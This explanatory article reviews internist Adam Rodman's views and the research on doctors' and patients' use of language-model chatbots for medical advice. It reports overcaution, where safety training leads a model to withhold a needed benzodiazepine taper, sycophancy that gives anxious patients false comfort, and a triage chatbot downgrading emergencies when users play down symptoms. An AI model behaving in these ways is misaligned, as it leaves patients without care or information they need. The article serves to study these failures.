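# Adam Rodman on the safe adoption of generative AI in clinical practice

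## Adam Rodman's position and the errors he warns of

Adam Rodman is a general internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School. He studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, perform on medical problems, and how doctors and patients use them. His university profile, Leverett House's *Dr. Adam Rodman*, lists him as director of AI programs at the hospital's Carl J. Shapiro Center for Education and Research, an associate editor of the journal NEJM AI, and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind post ties him to Google, whose language models his research compares with competitors' models.

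Rodman wants doctors and patients to use these systems, under certain conditions. In *A Doctor’s Guide to Using A.I. for Better Health* (2026), an essay for the New York Times, he calls language models, used appropriately, the greatest tool for empowering patients since the internet, but warns of new risks that nobody yet understands well. Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026) reports his view in milder terms, that they are a net good. His conditions are that doctors verify complex answers and rely on a model only as far as its accuracy warrants, that patients use chatbots alongside their doctor, and that prospective trials come before wide clinical deployment.

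He came to this view late. In *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?* (2024), an essay for Harvard Medical School's magazine, Rodman recalls that until ChatGPT appeared, he thought enthusiasts drastically underestimated how complex diagnosis is. In March 2023 he gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, his notes on a patient he had at first misdiagnosed. The model listed the correct diagnosis first and Rodman's mistaken one second. He then ran a formal test on published cases. In the same essay, he is pessimistic about the way some of the technology was then reaching clinics.

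### How doctors use the models

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on very large amounts of text to predict, word by word, how a passage is likely to continue. The model answers questions by producing such a continuation. In a 2024 essay, Rodman explains why text prediction might work for diagnosis. On his account, doctors store diseases in "scripts", groups of findings that belong together. For example, sudden shortness of breath brings to mind a blood clot in the lung or a heart attack, while breathlessness that worsens over months brings to mind heart failure. He thinks the statistical associations between words inside a model look much like those scripts.

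In a March 2026 WNYC radio interview, *A Doctor's Guide to AI Medical Advice*, Rodman estimated that roughly two-thirds of doctors use AI at least once a week, and he described two main uses. The first is the AI scribe, which listens to the visit and writes the note afterwards. The second is clinical decision support, meaning any tool that helps a clinician decide on diagnosis or treatment. Doctors once used reference books for this, and later expert-curated websites. Many now ask chatbots that search the medical literature. The most popular is OpenEvidence, and Rodman said that probably 100% of his own residents use it.

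These literature-searching chatbots first retrieve passages from guidelines, journal articles or expert summaries that seem relevant to the question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In Harvard DBMI's *Machine healing*, Rodman recalls that as a medical student he once spent two hours in a library finding papers on a patient whose illness had stumped the team, a search he can now do in 15 seconds. He told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion.

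The evidence supports his usage figures fairly well, but not completely. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association's poll of 1,692 physicians, found that 72% reported at least one use of AI in their practice. Summarizing research and standards of care was the most common use, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024; 28% used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes. The association asked about weekly use only outside work, so the results make Rodman's weekly figure plausible but don't confirm it. His Times essay also cites a survey in which nearly 66% of physicians reported using AI in 2024. If that is the association's 2024 survey, which has the same headline number, the figure is too high, because a later breakdown splits it into 48% who used AI in practice and 18% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

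Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a direct count of OpenEvidence users, published in JAMA in October 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. That total includes physician assistants and nurse practitioners, so it does not establish whether Rodman is right that a majority of doctors use the tool. The company's own estimates differ. Its representatives told NBC News that almost two-thirds of US physicians use it (*Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*, 2026), but two months later Spichak reported a company estimate of 40%.

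What users ask matters more for safety than how many users there are. Of 270 million queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management (deciding what to do for a patient, as distinct from naming the disease), and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. In his Times essay, Rodman names treatment plans as an area where models frequently fall short. The JAMA researchers also found that practitioners often asked about topics outside their own specialty, where a doctor is least equipped to notice a bad answer.

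### Invented facts and missing steps

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or misrepresents its source. Hallucinations occur because models generate likely continuations of a text, which need not be true. Rodman's strongest practical advice to colleagues in the WNYC interview was that a doctor who gets complex information from a chatbot has to verify it, because the model "can say things that are not true or misrepresent a paper", especially on very nuanced points. He granted that the models had become much better. In 2024 he had written that developers were reducing hallucinations but that he saw no reason to think they would ever eliminate them.

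Literature search helps with this problem but does not remove it. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health points out that the software can retrieve the wrong references. A model can also cite a real paper for something the paper does not contain. Doctors therefore have to check each claim against its source, which they may not have time to do in a busy clinic.

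Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether models could speed up that comparison. They gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions and relevant sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines, and told them to attach a supporting word-for-word quotation to every claim. Most models copied accurately. Claude Opus 5, for instance, attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of those claims. Even the best models achieved full support for just 72% to 78%. Usually the quotation supported part of the sentence but not every detail. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%, so most of the unsupported details were somewhere in the source. A doctor who reads only the quotation cannot tell these details from invented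 ones, and has to open the guideline.

Verification of this sort looks only for errors of commission, which are recommendations that are inappropriate for the patient, such as prescribing an opioid for the pain of a simple urinary tract infection. An error of omission leaves out an action the patient needed. For the same infection, an answer might name the right antibiotic but not tell the patient which symptoms should bring her back.

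Checking citations can expose an error of commission, because the doctor can look up the source for a bad recommendation and find that it is missing or concerns different patients. But the check can also miss such an error. An answer may accurately cite a paper showing that opioids relieve pain, even though the drug is wrong for this patient. With an omission, the doctor has nothing to look up, and every sentence in the answer may be true and every reference sound. To notice the gap, the doctor must already know what a complete plan contains, or compare the answer with a full guideline or a colleague's opinion. This adds weight to another warning Rodman gave on WNYC, which he called the bigger one for young doctors. Trainees who hand too much of their thinking to AI, he warned, may never learn to recognise when its advice makes no sense.

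Safety training can also cause omissions. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring), rates harm from omission from 0 to 4 and, separately, harm from commission from 0 to 3. One example involves benzodiazepines, sedatives that are dangerous to stop abruptly. A model may confirm the danger but leave out a schedule for reducing the dose, because its safety training discourages such instructions. The answer then contains nothing false, but the user still has no safe way to stop.

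### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The NOHARM benchmark (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) measures both kinds of error in management advice. Rodman is one of its senior authors, with Jonathan Chen of Stanford and Ethan Goh, who directs the ARISE research network.

Its cases come from written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor who is unsure about a patient sends a question to a specialist, who reads the chart and writes back. The team built 100 base cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 such consultations in 2023 and 2024, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. These 1,000 variants test whether irrelevant details affect a model's advice.

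In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure and heart rate. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and its answer was graded as having no error of either kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model whose answer the team presents as weaker, described a slower infusion after protective drugs as reasonable.

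To judge such answers, the team first needed a list of what a doctor might do in each case. It asked eight language models for appropriate and inappropriate actions and condensed their 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct ones. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a good answer should include the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means that recommending the action is an error of commission. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the experts saw no clear balance of benefit and harm. Errors are severe at ratings of 9 and 1, moderate at 8 and 2, and mild at 7 and 3. An error counted as severe only when all three physicians rated it so.

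Language models graded each answer by matching it to the experts' list. The team compared the grades with 1,410 labels from three physicians and found that the grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The main grader was Google's Gemini, which might have favoured Gemini models, so the team also tried a Claude model as grader. OpenAI's models still scored well under both.

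The team tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that search the literature. According to Palmer, if a doctor had followed the advice exactly as written, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for the clinical tools, which came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, and in 8.9% to 24.6% of cases for the general models, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and their share tended to be larger in weaker models. If doctors take Rodman's advice to verify answers to mean checking references, they are least likely to catch omissions, the most common severe errors in his own benchmark.

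Some of those omissions may result from strict grading. The grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But the instructions in the main comparison called for complete advice, and requiring all three experts to agree keeps most trivial gaps out of the severe category.

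An imaginary answer that recommends nothing carried more potential for harm than any language model the team evaluated. All of that harm comes from omissions, because such an answer cannot recommend anything wrong. The team takes the comparison as a reminder that withholding advice also harms patients, especially where specialists are scarce. Doing better than this answer is a low bar for the models, since a primary care doctor without a chatbot would still take some action.

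The team also tried having one model review another's answer, which gives another chance to catch omissions. This helped when a strong model did the final review. Reviewing a different model's answer scored 2.6 percentage points higher overall than self-review. Some combinations did no better than a single model.

Studies conflict on how far the clinical tools' lead extends beyond this benchmark. In June 2026, a study from NYU Langone Health in Nature Medicine, which Palmer describes, found that general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate's chatbot on two public question sets and on 100 questions from NYU's own doctors. The companies objected that general models could have seen the public answers in training. That objection does not apply to the 100 private questions, and Rodman, who took no part in the study, told Spichak that he found those results among the most compelling. Weeks later,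 *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), with Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, as lead author, reported that blinded physicians rated OpenEvidence above three general models on answers to more than 600 questions. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and paid the raters. In both studies, doctors had originally put their questions to the kind of tool that performed better.

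NOHARM avoids that bias because its questions were sent to human specialists. It also scores potential harm, whereas the other two studies relied largely on ratings of answer quality. It is probably the better guide to specialist-style management advice. However, its clinical tools came only from companies that chose to grant access and did not include UpToDate, and the differences among the four tools were too small to rank them. The team had also published 30% of the cases before testing some of the systems. To check whether this had inflated scores, it trained or prompted two systems to exploit the published cases. Their scores dropped on the private cases, but the team found no such pattern in the evaluated systems.

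"Potential for harm" is a judgement about written plans, since no doctor treated a patient using this advice. The team cautions against reading its percentages as rates of injury in practice. It chose the cases for their detail and clinical significance, and most concern puzzling outpatient problems, so the percentages may not apply to hospital wards or routine visits. The percentages also rest on the assumption that a doctor follows each plan exactly and adds nothing. In practice, a doctor might order a missing test unprompted, or might accept a bad suggestion because of automation bias, the habit of taking a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

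## When doctors trust the model too much or too little

Doctors can err by accepting a model's wrong advice or by dismissing its correct advice. The first mistake is automation bias, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, includes discounting information that contradicts the machine's output. Trust calibration means avoiding both mistakes by relying on a tool only as much as its accuracy on the task at hand warrants. Experiments with doctors have found both mistakes, sometimes in the same experiment.

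### Good advice that doctors leave unused

In late 2023, Rodman and his colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use only their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, while the other half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have seen the answers in training. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and sensible next steps. As Goh, Gallo and colleagues reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

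The trial did not measure whether the doctors saw the right answer and rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes all the proposed explanations as hypotheses, including poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and dismissal of correct suggestions. The comparison also favoured the model. The researchers had refined its prompt in advance, whereas the doctors wrote their own, and the 92% comes from only three runs through the cases. Other clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and summarised their findings, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

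A later trial suggests that much of the gap came from how doctors and the model exchanged information. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, again including Rodman, used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians. This time the researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the model's analysis before giving their own, 82% when they answered first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either assisted group. It had scored about the same in the earlier trial, so the structured exchange probably made the difference, although the two trials recruited different doctors at different times.

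GPT-4 also helped with treatment decisions, without any special set-up. For *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases with no single right answer. How to manage a two-centimetre lung nodule found by chance, for instance, depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for follow-up, will accept an invasive procedure and has a long life expectancy. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. The scores look low because an expert panel had given points for every reasonable answer it could think of.

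Part of this gain may come from the scoring, which did not deduct points for wrong answers and so gave longer answers more chances to score. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent nearly two minutes more on each case. In *Better Together*, the hospital's announcement of the results, Mitchell (2025) quotes Rodman as saying that it would be worth finding out whether the model merely encourages doctors to slow down and reflect. Mitchell adds that 3.7% of answers written with GPT-4 had potential for mild-to-moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of those written without it, while potential for severe harm was nearly identical. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review from October 2026, suggests that GPT-4 helped in this trial and not in the diagnostic one because of differences in the task, the available information, the scoring or the interaction.

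Better evidence of ignored advice comes from a randomized study that the NOHARM team ran alongside its benchmark. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) asked 101 generalist physicians to write management plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans modestly, but they still scored below those of leading models working alone. The team read the chats and found that doctors had averaged only 1.8 exchanges with GPT-5.4 per case and had left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Sometimes the doctor thought of an appropriate action that the model missed. The team calculated that if doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it.

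That calculation makes combining the lists look somewhat better than it would be in a clinic. Most severe errors in NOHARM are omissions, and a merged plan omits less. The raters also ignored financial costs and the burden on the health system, so they did not mark a plan down for either when it included many extra tests. Some doctors may have left out counselling or follow-up because they took it for granted rather than because they distrusted the model. Still, the diagnostic trial could not show whether doctors had received good advice, while the chats here show that they had it on the screen and did not use it.

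### Wrong advice that doctors accept

Qazi and colleagues inserted errors into a model's advice to find out what happens when it is wrong. Their trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in NEJM AI in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got versions with clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations.

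Doctors who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Bad advice still misled these doctors after twenty hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the training reduced the harm. It also had no group working without AI. On a case with a planted error, a doctor both received a misleading suggestion and missed out on a correct one, and the 14 points combine the two effects. The trial therefore cannot show whether doctors would have done better without GPT-4o.

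Rodman advises doctors to verify complex answers, but checking sources may not be enough to protect them from a model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer exam-style questions, then showed them an answer from a literature-searching model together with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they judged that none of the sources supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if they judged that at least one did.

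These are small numbers, and physicians already leaning towards the model's answer may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the finding weakens the case for citation checks as a safeguard, because many physicians gave up a correct answer even after looking at the sources. The same physicians also trusted the model too little at times, adopting its answer in only 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and the model was right.

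Both mistakes also appear in records from real clinics. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where staff could ask GPT-4o to comment on their notes during a visit. Most of the staff were clinical officers, non-physicians who may diagnose and prescribe independently. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them. The panel judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of these, or 58%. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

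Inertia may explain much of the clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice in these figures. In 62% of visits, the clinicians changed nothing after consulting the model. The researchers audited the most serious harmful recommendations and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who did nothing could therefore count as having followed bad advice, whereas good advice took effect only if the clinician revised the plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with a similar result, in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If effort is the main obstacle, telling clinicians to trust the model more, or less, will not change much.

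### Deciding whose answer to follow

Rodman does not think that results like Qazi's justify general suspicion of AI. In a reply to the trial, written with Zwaan and Shimizu, he first argues that wrong advice from a colleague also misleads doctors, so the drop in scores is not unique to AI.

Qazi's trial cannot test this, because no group in it received advice from a human. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues made the comparison in an older experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight cases with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced accuracy sharply, and the label made no significant difference.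 Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labeled as AI, but they were no better at resisting it.

This supports the first premise, at least for short written advice. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which answer follow-up questions fluently and at length. Gaube and colleagues also note that doctors typically ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software may offer its diagnosis before the doctor has formed a view. Even if the premise is entirely right, it concerns only the cause of the 14-point drop, and a hospital deciding whether to introduce a chatbot still has to consider how large the drop is.

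Their next premise is that doctors should not distrust the model uniformly, because they would then reject its correct advice too. In the dermatology study, which allows a rough check of this premise, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones after seeing the model's answers. Had they ignored the model, they would have avoided the 23 new errors but kept the 110 old ones. The margin is wide, although a count of exam questions doesn't measure how serious each error would be for a patient.

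Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu conclude that how much a doctor relies on the model should depend on how accurate the two are relative to each other, and on whether each tends to be right where the other is wrong. Their framework has four zones, called human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution.

Accuracy alone is not enough, as an invented example (not from their reply) shows. Suppose the doctor is wrong in 25 of 100 cases and the model in 10, and the final diagnosis must be one of their two answers. Always following the model gives 90 correct diagnoses. The pair can do better only if the doctor is right in some of the 10 cases the model gets wrong.

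| Model errors that the doctor shares | Cases where only one of them is right | Best possible score | What the pair must do to beat the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 100 | Settle more than 25 of the 35 correctly |
| 5 | 25 | 95 | Settle more than 20 of the 25 correctly |
| 10 | 15 | 90 | Impossible |

If the doctor also gets wrong every case the model gets wrong, choosing between their answers can't score above 90, and the score falls each time the doctor overrules a correct answer. If they never get the same case wrong, they disagree on 35 cases, and a perfect judge would score 100. But the doctor has to settle about 71% of those disagreements correctly just to match the model. Settling them by coin toss would give an average score of 82.5, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than always deferring to the model. Disagreements over treatment plans are easier to resolve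 well than disagreements over diagnoses, because a doctor can often combine two plans instead of choosing one. That is how the merged plans in the NOHARM calculation could outscore both contributors.

Doctors and AI models can make the same diagnostic errors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors questioned virtual patients by voice. A program listened and proposed diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis in an estimated 38.8% of cases when they could not see the suggestion and 55.8% when they could, a difference that was not statistically significant. The cases were deliberately hard, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the program.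 Schemes that rely on disagreement between doctor and model to prompt a second look can miss these shared errors.

Where the model is more accurate than the doctor and they make many of the same errors, leaving the decision to the model should give better results. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA in August 2026 that parts of medicine may soon reach that point. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they cite an analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. Teaming up improved results when the human was the better of the two and worsened them when the AI was. Emanuel and his co-authors partly blame algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Rodman's trials give them some support, since assisted doctors did not clearly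 outscore the model alone in any of them. But those trials, like most of the research behind the essay, used written cases, and two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI.

All these rules depend on the doctor knowing how accurate the model is, but doctors rarely know this for a particular patient. At best they have an average from a benchmark. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse on the NOHARM variants with irrelevant changes, so two patients with the same problem may get advice of different quality. They add that models cannot reliably indicate when an answer is uncertain.

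A Lahore University of Management Sciences trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, aims to give doctors that missing information. It has a planned enrolment of 50 and a start date of January 2026, and its registry entry lists it as still recruiting. The nudges show physicians the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The trial tests whether physicians then accept fewer wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1.

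Such signals can help only if the colour reflects whether the answer is right in that case. A reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis could mislead doctors much as the seemingly supportive sources did in the dermatology study. The X-ray experiment gives some reason for optimism. Doctors in it were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong, so a warning might reach doctors who already have doubts.

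### Doctors in training

A doctor who disagrees with the model needs clinical judgement to decide which of them is right. Rodman warns that trainees may never acquire that judgement if they lean on AI too early. He said on WNYC that the danger arises because the models can give very good recommendations, which gives trainees a strong incentive to hand over their reasoning.

The X-ray experiment suggests that expertise partly protects doctors from wrong advice. Among the internal and emergency doctors, who had less training in reading X-rays, 42% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, compared with 28% of radiologists. Radiologists also rated the wrong advice as poor, which the other doctors largely failed to do. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of general practice trainees in Germany, most participants insisted that the decision remained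 theirs, but three recalled a case in which a model's output had nearly influenced them too much.

None of this shows that early use of AI stunts a doctor's reasoning. Emanuel and his co-authors cite endoscopists whose skills declined after they began using AI during colonoscopies, but Rodman fears that trainees will never develop their skills in the first place. Testing his warning would require following trainees for years. Even short experiments are scarce, and *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, describes the evidence on automation bias at that stage of training as limited.

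Everett and colleagues tested an obvious precaution for trainees, which is to commit to an answer before consulting the model. Residents and senior doctors who answered first scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the model's analysis first. The model's second opinion was also not fully independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had. A trainee who wants an independent check is probably better off giving the model the facts of the case without their own diagnosis.

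## Patients who ask chatbots about their health

Patients are even less able than trainees to notice when a chatbot's medical advice makes no sense, and many already ask for it. According to Rodman's Harvard Gazette interview, about 32% of adults have turned to chatbots for medical advice, compared with 68% for search engines. Rodman does not discourage this, but he wants people to use chatbots mainly to prepare for an appointment or to understand one afterwards.

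Rodman's case starts from how little time patients get with doctors. In his Times essay, he writes that the average patient spends 18 minutes a year face to face with one. US law gives patients access to their medical notes, but most never look at them. Those who read them find jargon and sometimes "chart lore", doctors' term for wrong or discarded diagnoses that remain in a record. A chatbot can explain the jargon and help a patient decide what to raise in the time available.

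### Green, yellow and red questions

Rodman sorts health questions by a stoplight system.

| Colour | How safe | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Almost always | Planning diabetic meals around foods the patient likes; starting an exercise programme; common side effects of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Yellow | Sometimes, with a doctor involved | Preparing for a visit; understanding a visit afterwards; making sense of a test result |
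| Red | Never, for now | How to manage a condition; whether the doctor is prescribing the right drug; why the doctor chose one drug over another |

The colours reflect how much the right answer depends on the patient. A list of amlodipine's common side effects is the same for everyone, but whether amlodipine suits a particular patient depends on her other illnesses and drugs. Yellow questions fall in between, and the patient has to give enough background to get a useful answer.

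Rodman's essay contains a possible exception to "almost always." A man who wanted a healthier substitute for table salt poisoned himself with sodium bromide during a period when he was using ChatGPT. A question about replacing salt seems as green as one about meal plans. Nobody has his chat logs, so the chatbot's part is uncertain, but the doctors who reported the case found that ChatGPT produced an answer listing sodium bromide as a possible substitute.

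Chronic illness is even harder to fit into these categories. A caller to WNYC said she gives a chatbot her blood sugar readings and has used its advice to lower her A1C, a measure of average blood sugar. Rodman called health coaching one of the best uses of these models, with low potential for harm, though he would still want to know that his patients were doing it. But diet is a large part of managing diabetes, and managing a condition is on his red list. Someone who takes insulin may also need to adjust the dose when they change their meal plan.

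### Having the model interview the patient

Patients know more about their own health than anyone else, but they may not know which details distinguish one condition from another. Doctors learn this in training, and Rodman believes that models have picked up the pattern of doctors' questions from their training text. He therefore suggests asking the chatbot to conduct an interview. On WNYC he explained how he would do this for a headache:

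1. He would begin with a line or two about himself and the problem: a 41-year-old man with little medical history, a lot of recent stress and a pretty bad headache.
2. He would ask the model to question him so that he could prepare to talk to his doctor.
3. He would answer its questions.
4. He would ask for a short summary with the top three things to tell the doctor and the top three questions to ask.

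OpenNotes' *How to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large language models (LLMs)*, a guide for patients, suggests the same kind of interview.

Rodman warns that pasting in a complete medical record may make a chatbot's answers worse, because models handle large amounts of repetitive text poorly. For a bothersome cough, he suggests giving the model the existing notes and an update, asking for a concise summary, and then asking for three questions to take to the doctor.

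### Sycophancy and cyberchondria

Even a well-informed model can mislead through sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. One of the two harms Rodman describes is cyberchondria, in which searching for a mild symptom leads a person to more and more frightening explanations. Search engines had this effect long before chatbots existed. With a chatbot, each worried question about a headache can bring more detail about brain cancer, which prompts another worried question. Rodman told the Gazette that chatbots may make cyberchondria worse because they always sound authoritative and some users feel they have a relationship with them. He considers this possibility under-explored.

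The other harm is false comfort. People often seek a second opinion because they are anxious about a diagnosis and hope it is wrong, and a model's answer can shift towards what they want to hear.

Rodman advises patients to tell the model why they are asking. "I have a headache. What should I do?" is a poor prompt. In a better one, the patient explains that the headache is bad today, includes the last note from her primary care doctor and asks how to relieve the headache. Rodman says patients should call their doctor if a conversation increases their distress. This rule works only against cyberchondria, because a patient whom the chatbot has wrongly reassured feels better and sees no reason to stop.

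### Privacy

Rodman tells patients to remove names and other identifiers before they paste in medical notes, and he does the same with his own questions. He admits that this protection is limited, because "probably everything is potentially re-identifiable" now that language models exist. A note without a name may still mention a rare illness and the date of an operation, which together might identify the patient. Removing those details may also make the model's answer worse.

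Rodman is uneasy about new features from OpenAI and Anthropic that import health records automatically, because the records contain identifiers. He does not think giving data to an AI company is inherently riskier than giving it to a search engine, but people tend to tell chatbots more. The law may not protect patients much. *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026) warns of the risks of sharing records with tools that fall outside HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The law professor Glenn Cohen gives a similar warning in *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (Harvard Law Today, 2026).

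### What happens when people ask for medical advice

Rodman cites an Oxford study as evidence that how people interact with a model matters a great deal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios and asked them to say what might be wrong and what to do about it. The scenarios, written with doctors, ranged from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they preferred, such as a search engine.

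When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, no better than the control group.

In the university's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe three problems. Users often did not know what information to provide, slight changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that users could not tell apart. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) gives the example of two people with the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One described the "worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to go to hospital.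 The other described a "terrible" headache and was advised to lie down in a darkened room.

These results count against Rodman's praise of chatbots as a tool for empowering patients, because the chatbots did no better than ordinary internet searches. But the participants were trying to decide what was wrong and where to go for care, whereas Rodman mainly recommends chatbots to people who will see a doctor anyway. The models were also much older than those available in late 2026, and the participants were imagining an illness. His interview method might have helped with the first problem, since a doctor would ask how suddenly a headache began and how it compared with earlier ones.

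A second study tested a newer product, ChatGPT Health, without human users. OpenAI launched this health version of its chatbot in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgently the patient in each needed care. The team presented each scenario in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race or insurance, or having someone play down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well, but in 52% of the cases classed as emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In one asthma case, it listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

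It also suggested medical care that people did not need and correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases, according to Pulse Today. Its alerts directing users to a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

The study also supports Rodman's concern about false comfort. According to epocrates, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when someone played down the symptoms.

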